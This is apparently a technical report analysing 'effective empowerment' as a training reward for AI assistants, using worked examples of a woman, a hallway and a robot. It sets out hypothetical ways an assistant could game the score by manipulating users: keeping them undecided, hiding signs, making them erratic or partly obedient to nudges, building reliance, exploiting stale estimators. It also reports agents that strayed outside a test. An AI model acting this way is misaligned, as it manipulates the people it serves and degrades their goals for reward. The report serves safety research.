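With the environment and the person's later habits held fixed, effective empowerment is a concave function of her current choice probabilities. In the outcome form of the formula, H(S′ | s) is concave in those probabilities, and the subtracted term, H(S′ | A, s), is linear because it is an average weighted by them. A concave function cannot have a second, lower peak. So if her probabilities move in a straight line from her present habit to a mix that attains the capacity, the score never falls on the way and reaches its maximum at the end.

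Once a person's habits reach the channel's capacity, an assistant can raise the score at that state only by improving the channel, for example by opening a third door. Making her choices more varied, or pushing them past the best mix, does not help. If she ends up taking the right door 99% of the time, the score falls back to 0.081 bits.

The most random mix of choices doesn't always score highest. Suppose the right door jams half the time, and she goes left whenever it does. The score then peaks at 0.322 bits, when she tries the right door 40% of the time. If she chooses by flipping a fair coin, the score is only 0.311 bits, because she tries the unreliable door more often.

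A more extreme case is Jung and colleagues' agent, which has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. Choosing evenly among all 100 gives an action entropy of 6.64 bits but scores only 0.081 bits, the same as the woman's 99% habit. A mix with an action entropy of one bit can reach the capacity, so an assistant would be rewarded for making this agent's choices less random.

How much an assistant could gain from randomness depends on how much of the capacity the person already uses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 states, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Each outcome was equally likely to be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it. The average capacity was 0.585 bits and the person's choices carried 0.497 bits, so random choice could have added at most 0.088 bits. But the goal varied, which made the person unpredictable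 to an observer. With a single lasting goal, the same way of choosing would score zero, and an assistant could gain up to the full 0.585 bits by making the choices more random.

### Which kinds of randomness count

The score usually falls when a person is erratic in the sense that her actions stop having the effects she intends. Suppose the woman who chooses left 99% of the time has a robot that misreads her signal and takes her to the wrong room one time in ten. The capacity is then only 0.531 bits, and her score drops from 0.081 bits to 0.025. Belikov describes the same effect in an agent that runs low on energy and loses precise control of its motors. The results of its actions become less predictable, so its empowerment falls, which gives it a reason to recharge.

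This protection works only if the slip happens after the assistant has recorded the action. If the woman chooses a door by pressing a button and the robot misreads a correct press, the slip is noise between her action and its outcome. But if her finger hits the wrong button, the robot records that button as her action and opens the matching door, so the slip becomes part of her policy. If she means to go left 99% of the time and her finger misses one time in ten, she presses the right-hand button in 10.8% of cases. Her score rises from 0.081 to 0.494 bits, even though she now ends up in the wrong room one time in ten. None of the estimators can detect which button she meant to press. A tired or clumsy person could therefore score higher than a careful one, provided the machinery reliably carries out the mistaken presses.

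Randomness in later choices reduces the credit for earlier ones, but it can raise the total score. Suppose an inner door connects the two rooms, and an hour after her first choice the woman goes through it one time in ten for no particular reason. Her first choice now carries less information about which room she ends up in, just as it would if the robot had misread her signal. If she used the 99% habit at the first door, that choice now carries 0.025 bits about her final room instead of 0.081. But her decision at the inner door carries 0.469 bits, so the two decisions together score 0.494 bits before any discounting.

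In these cases the randomness counts because it changes which room she is in, but the formula also counts much smaller traces, whether or not they matter to anyone. Belikov imagines a robot with a notebook and points out that a policy trained on this kind of information might learn to fill the notebook with random symbols, since each symbol is freely chosen and remains readable afterwards. Such an agent might also get stuck flipping a switch with many settings.

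In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the state is the program written so far, and in the paper's formal model the person can add to it but never delete. Every later version therefore contains each word she wrote. Once the later text is known, a word's remaining entropy is zero, so the mutual information between the word and that text equals the word's action entropy. Under an exact measure of effective empowerment, a programmer who picked variable names at random would score higher than one who followed a consistent naming scheme.

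Physical movements raise a related problem because their size has no natural limit. Belikov models an outcome as the action plus noise, both normally distributed, and shows that an agent can raise its empowerment just by making larger movements. When the noise is small, doubling the spread of the movements adds almost exactly one bit. For a person at a steering wheel, the score would be higher for wide swings than for small corrections. Belikov suggests restricting the range of actions, which caps the gain, or adding noise to the observations. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that the mutual information for continuous actions can also depend on how finely the sensors measure. A random sidestep affects the score if the robot records the woman's position to the centimeter, but not if it records only which room she is in.

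A person's randomness therefore raises effective empowerment when it is part of the action the assistant records, affects the recorded future, and brings the mix of choices closer to one that attains the capacity. Pulling at locked doors does not meet these conditions, but making mistakes that the system carries out can.

### The distance to the farthest outcome

The geometric account in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* seems at first to rule out this incentive. It equates mutual information with the distance from the person's average future to the farthest corner of a shape, whose corners are the futures that her actions lead to:

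I(A; S⁺ | s) = max over a of D_KL( ρ(S⁺ | s, a) ‖ ρ(S⁺ | s) ).

Here ρ(S⁺ | s, a) is the distribution of future states after action a, and ρ(S⁺ | s) is that distribution averaged over the person's actions. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the equation held for every human policy, the score would measure the size of the shape.

The equation fails when her choices do not attain the capacity, as with the seven-in-ten habit, and the error grows as her habits become more fixed. With the 99% habit and both doors open, the corners are 0.0145 and 6.64 bits from the average future. The mutual information is 0.081 bits, but the equation would give about 80 times as much.

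*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), which Myers and colleagues cite, explains why. It shows that when an agent's mix of learned skills maximizes the mutual information, every skill in use leads to a distribution of states equally far from the overall average, and no available skill leads to one farther away. The average distance is guaranteed to equal the largest one only at this maximum. For the woman in the hallway, this happens when she chooses with a fair coin, which puts both corners one bit from the average.

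Away from that mix, the two quantities can move in opposite directions:

| How often she goes left | Mutual information | Distance to the farthest corner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.881 | 1.74 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 6.64 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 9.97 |

An assistant rewarded for the distance to the farthest corner would gain by making the woman more settled, as long as she still used the other door occasionally, whereas one rewarded for mutual information would gain by making her less settled. The capacity, one bit in every row, lies between the two numbers or equals both. This is because, as Eysenbach and colleagues explain, the capacity is the smallest value that the distance to the farthest corner can take as the average moves. When the two numbers are far apart, a person's habits may fall well short of using the full capacity.

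The mistake does not affect how the assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains, because its reward averages over the actions the person actually takes. But it matters when interpreting a rising score, because the woman adds 0.919 bits by tossing a coin without moving either corner.

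## Purposeful variety, random variety and the link to reward

A person's choices can vary because her aims vary. The woman in the hallway may go to the garden when she wants fresh air and to the study when she wants to read. A robot that knows only where she is standing can't predict which door she will take, although she always has a reason. Rewarding the robot when her choices vary and make a difference might then amount to rewarding it for serving both of her aims. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* defends its method on similar grounds, arguing that helping people reach points where they have many choices is useful to most of them and requires no guess about what any one of them wants.

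How far this answers the worry depends on how much of the variety comes from goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived a way to separate that part from the rest. Figures without a named source are original calculations from the definitions.

### From attained goals to possible influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine an observer who does not know the person's goal G and considers N candidates equally likely. The goal stays the same for a limited number of steps, and the observer sees the resulting course of events, ξ. Goal revelation, I(G; ξ | s), is the number of bits that these events tell the observer about the goal. They prove that

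B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s).

E(s), on the right, is capacity-based empowerment, with the maximum taken over every way of reacting to events. The quantity with the arrow is directed information, which adds up, at each step, the information that the person's actions so far provide about the next state beyond what the earlier states provide.

Ordinary mutual information can mislead when people react to what happens. Suppose the robot opens one of the two doors at random and the woman always walks through the open one. Her movements share one bit of mutual information with the course of events, although she decided nothing. The directed information is zero, because an observer who sees which door is open already knows where she will go. For a single choice in a known state, directed information equals effective empowerment one step ahead.

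On the left, B(s) is a lower bound on how much events reveal about the person's goal, calculated from how often she would attain each goal if she pursued it. An observer can guess her goal by checking which of the candidates came true. If she usually attains what she pursues, this guess is usually right, so the events must reveal a good deal about her goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result relating guessing errors to uncertainty, converts the success rate into a bound in bits. With four candidate goals, the bound is 1.37 bits if she attains each of them 90% of the time and 0.21 bits if she attains each half of the time. The calculation assumes that no course of events satisfies more than one goal.

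The success rates come from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which combines them into a measure called individual power. B(s) rises with individual power but is a different number. For a fully rational person making a single choice, the simplest version of individual power is at least as large as the capacity, while B(s) can never exceed the capacity. Heitzig and Potham note that their comparison with capacity does not hold for people who make mistakes, because only individual power takes the mistakes into account.

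The chain holds in one direction only. If a person can reliably attain her goals, then events reveal those goals and her actions have influence. But her actions can have a lot of influence even when events reveal nothing about her goals, and events can reveal a lot about her goals even when she attains none of them. An assistant trained on effective empowerment raises her influence, the third quantity in the chain, but this does not guarantee that events reveal her goals or that she attains them.

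Capacity, goal revelation and B(s) can rank states differently even when every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 states in 1,000 environments. The best state was the same by capacity and goal revelation in 58% of these environments, and by goal revelation and B(s) in 42%.

### One score for two kinds of variety

The gap between influence and revelation has an exact size:

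I(A → ξ | s) = I(G; ξ | s) + I(A → ξ | G, s).

The last term, goal-blind influence, is the influence that would still look random to someone who knew the goal. It comes from mistakes, exploration or deliberate randomization. If the person has a plan for each goal that leaves nothing to chance, the term is zero and all of her measured influence is goal revelation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider this the typical case.

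The table applies the formula to the woman's choice between two working doors. The last column shows how often she ends up in the room she wants.

| What she wants and how she chooses | Goal revelation | Goal-blind influence | Effective empowerment | Gets what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each room equally often, no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Each room equally often, wrong door 1 time in 10 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1 | 90% |
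| Garden 9 times in 10, no mistakes | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 100% |
| Garden 9 times in 10, wrong door 1 time in 10 | 0.211 | 0.469 | 0.680 | 90% |
| Always the garden, no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always the garden, but tosses a fair coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The first and last rows both have one bit of effective empowerment, but that bit fully reflects what she wants in the first row and not at all in the last. An estimator that uses only states and actions returns one bit in both cases, however much data it has.

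The table also shows when an assistant would gain from her mistakes. If she wants each room equally often, mistakes leave the score at one bit, so the assistant has no reason to cause or prevent them. If she wants the garden nine times in ten, mistakes raise the score from 0.469 to 0.680 bits while goal revelation falls by more than half. The reply that variety reflects many goals is therefore strongest for people whose goals already vary a lot, and weakest for someone with one settled aim, who scores zero even though she gets what she wants.

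Repeated choices can increase the difference. Suppose the woman returns to the hallway ten times while her goal stays the same, and the state includes a record of her earlier choices. If she is pursuing one of two equally likely goals, her first choice reveals it and the other nine add nothing, for a total of one bit. If she tosses a coin every time, the total is ten bits. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, a person pursuing one of N goals never needs more than log₂ N bits of influence. Without the record, each of her purposeful choices would look as unpredictable as the first and count as a full bit. Adding the record would therefore lower the score for purposeful behavior and leave the score for coin tossing unchanged.

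An assistant may also get no credit for serving many goals that call for the same action. Suppose the garden door leads to the garden, the bus stop and the neighbors, and the woman has no use for the other door. Keeping the garden door in order helps with all three goals, but she always makes the same choice in the hallway, so this help scores zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that how much behavior can reveal about goals depends on the number of distinct behaviors, not the number of goals. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviors, those behaviors can reveal at most one bit about the goal.

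### When every goal leads to the wrong outcome

An assistant can fail completely and still get a score that consists entirely of goal revelation. Suppose the woman wants each room equally often, and the robot takes her to the room she chooses nine times in ten and otherwise leaves her in the hallway. An observer learns which room she wanted when she arrives in one and learns nothing when she is left in the hallway, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

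Now somebody swaps two wires, so the robot takes her to the study when she heads for the garden, and vice versa. An observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal as well as before, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. Her success rate drops from 90% to zero, and B(s) from 0.531 bits to zero. Effective empowerment stays at 0.9 bits, because her choice of door still predicts where she ends up as well as it did before.

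Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any rearrangement of which goal leads to which outcome, provided the goals are equally likely. If pursuing one goal never attained another before the rearrangement, and every goal now leads to a different outcome, the person attains none of her goals. So no formula based on goal revelation alone can guarantee that people get what they want.

The proof assumes that the person keeps acting as before. The woman would probably notice the swap after a few trips and start heading for the room she does not want. Her success rate would recover, again with no change in the score. The result is therefore most worrying where people can't work out the new arrangement or take a long time to learn it.

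Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had already noticed a one-step version of the problem. They study interfaces that translate a person's signals, such as hand gestures, into the actions of a machine. Scrambling the keys of a keyboard does not change how much information a keypress carries about the next character, but it makes typing much harder. Their remedy assumes that people give more random commands when an interface confuses them. They therefore add the mutual information between the current state S and the command X, which gives

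[H(X) − H(X | S)] + [H(X | S) − H(X | S, S′)] = H(X) − H(X | S, S′).

The first bracket penalizes commands that look random given the state, but the second rewards them by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. The sum does add credit for responding reliably to circumstances. The woman who chooses her door by the weather, and whose effective empowerment was zero, scores one bit here if dry and wet days are equally common, but so does a woman who tosses a coin. On a keyboard where every key produces a different character, the sum is H(X), so a confused typist who hit keys at random would get the highest score.

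### The guarantee about reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a more general defense of effective empowerment, a theorem that connects it to how much reward people obtain. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- People are Boltzmann-rational. They choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total discounted reward they can expect after it. With β = 0 they choose at random, and with a high β they almost always choose the best action.
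- Rewards are spread evenly. Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely to describe what a person wants.
- Every state is reachable from the starting state, a condition called ergodicity.
- The horizon is long, which means that γ is close to 1.

Let F be the discounted sum of effective empowerment over the whole interaction, in nats, and let J be the average reward that people obtain. The theorem states that

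√F ≤ (β/e) · J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) · √F,

where e is about 2.718. For a fixed β, a higher score therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The average runs over everything a person might want, or over a population of people with different aims. It does not protect a particular person with a particular goal.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) restates the theorem for AI agents that act alone and tests whether agents with higher effective empowerment also obtain more reward. It uses a contrastive estimator similar to the one in ESR. On three of the four websites in a web-browsing benchmark, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. Across all combinations of model and website, it was 0.39.

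The exceptions involved variety that did not help with the task. In a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, and the smaller ones had higher empowerment scores. They invented many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and the estimator counted this as influence. One model also had a high empowerment score on the tasks for a copy of Reddit, where 40% of its attempts strayed to real websites outside the test. Even so, effective empowerment was a better guide to reward than randomness alone. Across the customer-service tasks, its rank correlation with reward was 0.71, compared with −0.54 for action entropy. The study only compared existing models, so it can't show how training them to raise the score would affect the correlation.

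### What the proof establishes

The proof of the theorem begins with an argument that would exclude random variety if it held at ordinary horizons. If the future state is distant enough, a single action no longer affects where the person will be, because she will have moved many times since. The action can still be informative about that state if it reveals her goal, since her goal affects where she spends her time. Her actions therefore can't carry more information about the distant future than they carry about her goal. An action chosen by coin toss carries no information about her goal, so it would bring the assistant no reward. But Myers and colleagues trained their assistants with γ = 0.9, which puts the future state nine steps ahead on average. At that distance, a random action can still affect where she ends up, and so can still add to the reward.

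The long horizon also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the woman can move freely between two rooms at every step and all of her reward comes from one of them. The theorem scales rewards so that the total over all time is at most 1, so each step in the right room is worth less as the horizon grows. With β = 5, she chooses the better room 61% of the time if γ is 0.9, but only 51% of the time if γ is 0.99. As γ approaches 1, her choices become random, F falls to zero, and the theorem guarantees only that her reward is not negative. For her to choose the better room 90% of the time, β would have to be about 24 when γ is 0.9 and about 222 when γ is 0.99, which makes the factor e/β about nine times smaller.

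The step that introduces reward also has a gap. A lemma shows that the choices of a person with a given β can carry at most (β/e)² nats of information about her goal. The proof then multiplies this limit by the square of her average reward, which is at most 1. This gives a stricter limit that the lemma doesn't support. For example, suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the valuable one, and β = 1. The person picks the better option 73% of the time, and her choice carries 0.111 nats about which one she prefers. This is within the lemma's limit of 0.135 nats but above the stricter limit of 0.072. The theorem might hold in some other form, but this argument does not prove it.

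It is also unclear whether J measures only how well people attain their goals. Myers and colleagues call it a "MaxEnt" objective, a term for objectives that reward randomness as well as results. Song and colleagues write the reward for randomness as a bonus of −(1/β) log π for each action, where π is the probability of choosing that action. With β = 1, a person who chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin earns a bonus of 0.69 at every step before discounting, while her goal can earn her at most 1 in total. If J takes this form, someone could satisfy the guarantee by acting erratically.

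### If the assistant can change beta or the goals

Even if the theorem holds as stated, its guarantee does not cover a person whose reliability the assistant can change. The theorem allows for some adaptation, because it assumes that people choose their actions in light of what the assistant does, but it keeps β and the distribution of goals fixed.

Suppose F is 0.04 nats and β is 2, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27. If the assistant makes the person more erratic, so that β falls to 1 and F stays the same, the guaranteed minimum doubles to 0.54. If the assistant instead makes her more reliable and β rises to 4, the minimum falls to 0.14. The guaranteed minimum is therefore higher when she is worse at getting what she wants. The formula only describes which combinations of score and reward are possible at each value of β, so it can't show whether a change in β helped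 her.

Changes in goals also undermine the guarantee. If an assistant leads people to want whatever is easiest to reach, the assumption that rewards are evenly spread no longer holds. Myers and colleagues note that most other distributions of goals would require correcting the formula. Even then, J would measure success by the new goals, so a woman whom the robot had persuaded to stop wanting the garden would count as fully satisfied in the study.

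Knowing her goals before and after the change would not settle which ones the assistant should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines AI systems that can influence what a person wants. It assumes that the system knows the person's preferences and how they change, but still finds no neat solution to the ethical questions that such influence raises. Effective empowerment requires no information about goals, so its value can't show whether a person is still pursuing her original goals.

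## Ways an assistant could raise the score by acting on the person

A policy-dependent score gives an assistant a reason to act on a person only if the assistant can affect how she decides, where she has to decide, or how well the estimator predicts her. The example of the woman in the hallway and her robot can illustrate each of these. Scenarios and figures without a named source were derived for this report, not observed in trained assistants.

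### Choosing where the person has to decide

Suppose the woman's policy never changes. When the garden door is open, she always goes to the garden and stays there to read. When it is shut, she picks one of two other rooms at random at every step. With a one-step horizon, each random choice scores one bit and each predictable move scores zero.

The full objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds up such scores over time, weighting the score t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a robot that opens the garden door at once scores 0 bits. It scores 6.5 bits if it keeps the door shut for ten steps, and 10 if it never opens it. Capacity-based empowerment reverses this ranking. Opening the door scores 10.6 bits and keeping it shut scores 10, because an open door gives the woman three destinations instead of two, and once in the garden she could always get up and leave.

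The robot in this example can raise its score without making her erratic, by keeping her where she is already undecided and away from the place where she has made up her mind. Dead End, a simulation by Franzmeyer and colleagues covered in the next section, bears on this problem. Comparing scores at a single state can miss the effect of where the robot keeps her. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores this way, and they point out that a deployed objective would add up scores over all the states the robot's policy visits, which can change how a policy scores.

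A robot can also create indecision by making the better option worse. Suppose the woman is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, the garden is worth 1 to her and the study is worth 0. She picks the garden 99.3% of the time, and her choice scores 0.058 bits. If the robot parks a noisy mower in the garden, making it worth 0 too, she chooses evenly and scores one bit. She would score the same if the robot raised the study's worth to 1 by furnishing it. But moving the mower may take one step, while furnishing the study may take ten. If she faces this choice at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the robot's discounted total is 9.1 bits with the mower and 3.9 bits with the furniture.

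Making the assistant shortsighted would not solve this, because the mower raises the score almost immediately. It would also make the assistant much less useful. When Myers and colleagues tested a version that considered only the immediate score, it did far worse in the grid with movable blocks than the version with γ = 0.9.

### Changing how the person decides

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) offer a test for whether a system has a reason to control some variable, which here would be the human policy. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the system's decision, its reward and the variables in between, and arrows from causes to effects. They then suppose that the system could choose its effect on the variable separately from all its other effects. If that choice would make a difference to the expected reward under every optimal policy,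 the system has an "instrumental control incentive". They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from the variable to the reward.

With effective empowerment, arrows always lead from the human policy to the reward, because the formula contains that policy. Arrows also lead from the assistant's decisions to the human policy if the person can learn, get used to things or become confused, but not if she is a simulated person whose behavior the designers have frozen.

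Capacity-based empowerment still depends partly on the person's habits, because they determine which states she reaches. A robot that adds up capacity over time could therefore raise its score by getting her used to places with many doors, but not by getting her to choose a door at random in any one of those places.

The diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, or in which direction the system would push. For effective empowerment, the formula determines the direction, which is usually toward more randomness for someone with settled habits. The test also leaves out side effects, so if an assistant made a person erratic without gaining anything from it, the definition would not count that as an incentive.

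The robot can change how she chooses by withholding information. Suppose the garden and the study trade places behind the two doors at random each morning. The robot's record includes the arrangement, and a sign shows the woman which door leads to the garden. She always wants the garden, so her choice is predictable from the arrangement and scores zero. If the robot takes down the sign, she has to guess. Her choice then scores one bit, but she gets to the garden only half the time.

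Giving her more information can also raise the score. If she didn't know there was a library behind the second door, telling her may lead her to use both doors, which could also give a score of one bit. The robot gets the same reward whether it informs her or withholds the information.

Learning often lowers the score. Someone trying two routes to the bus stop uses both equally often at first and later takes the quicker one 99 times in 100, so her score drops from one bit to 0.081 bits. A robot that kept changing which route was quicker would keep her experimenting and keep its own reward high.

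Goal-based measures still give an assistant an incentive to change people's beliefs. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that is rewarded for how well people could attain a wide range of goals. They expect it to give people false beliefs about each other's behavior when accurate beliefs would lead everyone to a worse outcome. The robot has no reason to make people act randomly, because that would lower their success. But its policy still affects the reward it receives, which Heitzig and Potham identify as a case of "performative reinforcement learning", a term for learning in settings that change in response to the learner's policy.

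### When changing someone pays off

Changing a person's habits usually takes time, and the assistant may score low in the meantime. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies this trade-off for preferences. It compares a system's policy with an "inaction policy", under which the system does nothing and people's preferences develop naturally. The system has an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would under inaction.

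The definition can also be applied to habits, but it then includes harmless changes. If the robot repairs the garden door and the woman starts using it, her habits differ from what they would have been if the robot had done nothing. Applying the definition can show that the assistant has a reason to change her, but someone still has to judge whether the change is good for her.

The paper also proves a theorem for a simplified case with two possible sets of preferences, an irreversible switch from one to the other and no chance events. If the average reward after the switch is higher than any policy could achieve without it, influencing the person's preferences is optimal over a long enough horizon, however much reward it loses at first.

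A similar calculation works for habits. Suppose the robot can replace a person's settled habit with coin tossing, but this takes k steps, during which the robot scores nothing. The robot gains overall if γ^k is greater than the person's present score in bits. If she goes left 99% of the time, the robot gains by spending up to 23 steps when γ is 0.9 and up to 250 when γ is 0.99. If she goes left 70% of the time, the limits are 1 and 12 steps. The robot can therefore spend longer disrupting a more settled habit and still gain overall.

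A shorter horizon therefore rules out slow campaigns but still allows quick actions, such as taking down a sign. It can even make things worse by leaving out later harm. The paper gives the example of clickbait, which gets a recommender system more clicks today but loses the user's trust later. Similarly, a woman tired of guessing might stop using the hallway, and only a robot with a long enough horizon would account for that loss.

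Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out an exact threshold for an AI adviser that earns its reward from a user's approval. The variable it can change is the user's reliance, which is the probability that she follows the advice instead of doing what she would have done anyway. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and costs c in approval now. It closes a fraction η of the gap between her present reliance and full reliance. Each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round, and reliance fades at a rate δ. For a user who starts with no reliance, the first such message pays for itself when

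γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

With c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and no fading, the threshold is about 0.909. If γ is 0.95 and reliance returns to zero after each session, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A developer who tested the adviser only in short sessions would see no sign of the problem. The reward here is approval, so the numbers don't carry over to empowerment, but with either reward the adviser takes a one-time loss and benefits for as long as the person stays changed.

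### Incentives that a training method can hide

An assistant does not necessarily act on every incentive in its reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates three conditions. An incentive is "present" if some behavior would improve performance. It is "revealed" to a learning system if the system, given enough capacity and training, would come to show that behavior more often than chance. It is "pursued" if the system actually shows the behavior. The paper focuses on "auto-induced distributional shift", in which an algorithm changes the data it later receives. For example, a recommender could predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

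The researchers built small tests in which a learner should ignore the future. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one. The learner is supposed to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, many learners began to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged, because the selection step favored learners that gave up some current reward for more reward later.

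Q-learning, a simple learning method, also failed in three of five runs without any selection step, even though it gave future rewards no weight. In those three runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time, probably because a learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation seems to go along with high rewards.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. Selection made the recommender's predictions more accurate and also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a weak system might pass a test that a stronger one would fail. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier changes, largely solved the problem in the small tests but not in the news simulation. The simulation assumed that articles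 change readers, so it isn't evidence about real readers.

The objective used by Myers and colleagues includes future scores by design, so their assistants are openly rewarded for planning ahead. The findings matter more for developers who hope that a shortsighted assistant will leave people's habits alone. If they train twenty such assistants on live users and keep those with the highest final scores, that selection could favor an assistant that happened to unsettle its users early on.

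### Rewards from an outdated estimate

The estimator learns a person's habits from recordings, so it can lag behind when those habits change. Suppose the woman has long taken the left door 99 times in 100 and now starts choosing by a fair coin flip. While the network that isn't given her action still predicts the old habit, the robot scores 0.01 bits when she goes left and 6.64 bits when she goes right. The average is 3.33 bits, although a choice between two doors can carry at most one bit.

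If the network that does see her action is accurate, the average reward in such cases is

true mutual information + D_KL(present outcomes ‖ outcomes the old estimate predicts).

In the example, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 2.33. The second term is a bonus for departing from old habits, and switching to always taking the right door would earn more than choosing randomly, at 6.64 bits every time. Someone who used to choose evenly between the two doors gets no such bonus, because each choice earns exactly one bit whatever she does next.

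The bonus disappears once the network learns the woman's new behavior, so the robot would have to disrupt her repeatedly to keep getting it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly the network discards old data. Suppose the network always fits the last 1,000 steps perfectly, and the robot can freely switch her between always going left and always going right. If it switches her every 1,000 steps, its average reward is about 1.44 bits per step, the highest possible with any regular schedule. If it switches her every 500 steps, the network's data always contains equal numbers of both choices, and the reward is one bit per step, the same as for coin tossing. With much longer intervals, the average falls toward zero. Her true score is zero in all of these cases, apart from the moments of switching, because she is following a fixed routine.

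Repeated disruption can therefore raise the score, but only under fairly narrow conditions. The advantage over coin tossing disappears if each switch reduces the robot's reward by more than about 440 bits. An assistant with γ = 0.9 also gives almost no weight to rewards 1,000 steps away, so it could learn to cause a switch for the immediate bonus but could hardly plan the whole cycle. The order of training also reduces the bonus, because Myers and colleagues update the networks before the assistant, though some lag remains because the buffer contains old recordings.

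The danger is greater if developers train the estimator once, freeze it, and let the assistant keep learning with live users. The estimator then never adjusts to new behavior, so if a woman reversed her old habit, the assistant would receive 6.64 bits per choice indefinitely.

A remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose for recommender systems can run into this problem. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts, so that the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The equivalent here would be to score the robot by how much influence a stored model of the original woman would have in the situations the robot creates. Both the simulated choices and their probabilities would have to come from the stored model. If developers combined the woman's real choices with the stored probabilities, they would recreate the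 frozen estimator and reward the robot for every departure from her old habits.

### Making a person easy to steer

Suppose the robot flashes a light over one of the two doors, chosen by a fair coin, and the woman always goes where the light is. If the light is the robot's current action and not part of the state, the definition in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives one bit, because it doesn't take that action into account. The estimator gives zero, because both of its networks receive the action and can already predict her choice. Myers and colleagues suggest that this input helps the assistant learn by making the estimate less noisy. They don't say it was meant to protect against nudges.

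In the paper's formal model, the person and the robot act at the same moment and respond only to the state, so the person could not react to a light the robot flashes in the same step. In a real system, one recorded step may last several seconds, which is long enough for the robot to flash a light and the person to follow it.

Earlier nudges are harder to account for because the robot's current action doesn't reveal them. If the robot whispered "left" a minute ago, the definition and the estimator both give zero when the state records the whisper and one bit when it doesn't. A longer history helps only if it includes the whisper or some trace of it. In their proofs, Myers and colleagues use a version of the score that takes into account all past states and all of the person's past actions, but not the robot's, so it would still miss a whisper that left no trace in the states.

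With a writing assistant, for example, the recorded state might be only the document. If the writer reads a suggestion, dismisses it and then types it out in her own words, it appears in the record as her own idea.

Even a complete record doesn't remove the incentive when a person follows only some of the nudges. Suppose the woman follows the light with some probability and otherwise goes left 99% of the time, as is her habit. The table shows her effective empowerment in bits.

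| How often she follows the light | Random light, not recorded | Random light, recorded | Light always on the right, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 20% | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.738 |
| 50% | 0.819 | 0.523 | 1.000 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody records the light, the robot scores highest when the woman always obeys it. If the light is recorded, full obedience scores zero, but partial obedience still scores much higher than her old habit. The robot then does best by always pushing her toward the door she rarely uses and having her give in about half the time. Recording the light therefore removes the reward for controlling her completely, but the robot can still raise its score by making her erratic.

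The woman in the table behaves like the user in Oberman's model, who either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway. In that model, a sufficiently patient adviser rewarded for approval pushes reliance toward 100% if reliance doesn't fade. An adviser rewarded for effective empowerment, with its advice on record, would have no reason to push reliance much beyond 50%.

Capacity-based empowerment is one bit in every cell of the table, because the woman could always ignore the light. A robot trained on it gets no extra reward for making her obedient. But the score also wouldn't drop if she became obedient for some other reason, so developers could not use it to detect that the robot was making all her choices.

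### What each training setup allows

Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind of assistance paired an assistant with a simulated user. Training on recordings or with live users would give the assistant different ways to raise the score.

| Training setup | Steering her to undecided moments | Changing her habits | Exploiting outdated estimates | Exploiting nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
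| Recordings only | Possible if the recordings show which actions lead there | Possible only if people in the recordings changed in response to an assistant | Not possible during training | Possible if people followed hints that are missing from the record |
| Simulated person with frozen behavior | Possible | Not possible | Mostly not possible | Possible only if the simulated person reacts to hints |
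| Live users, or simulated people who learn | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

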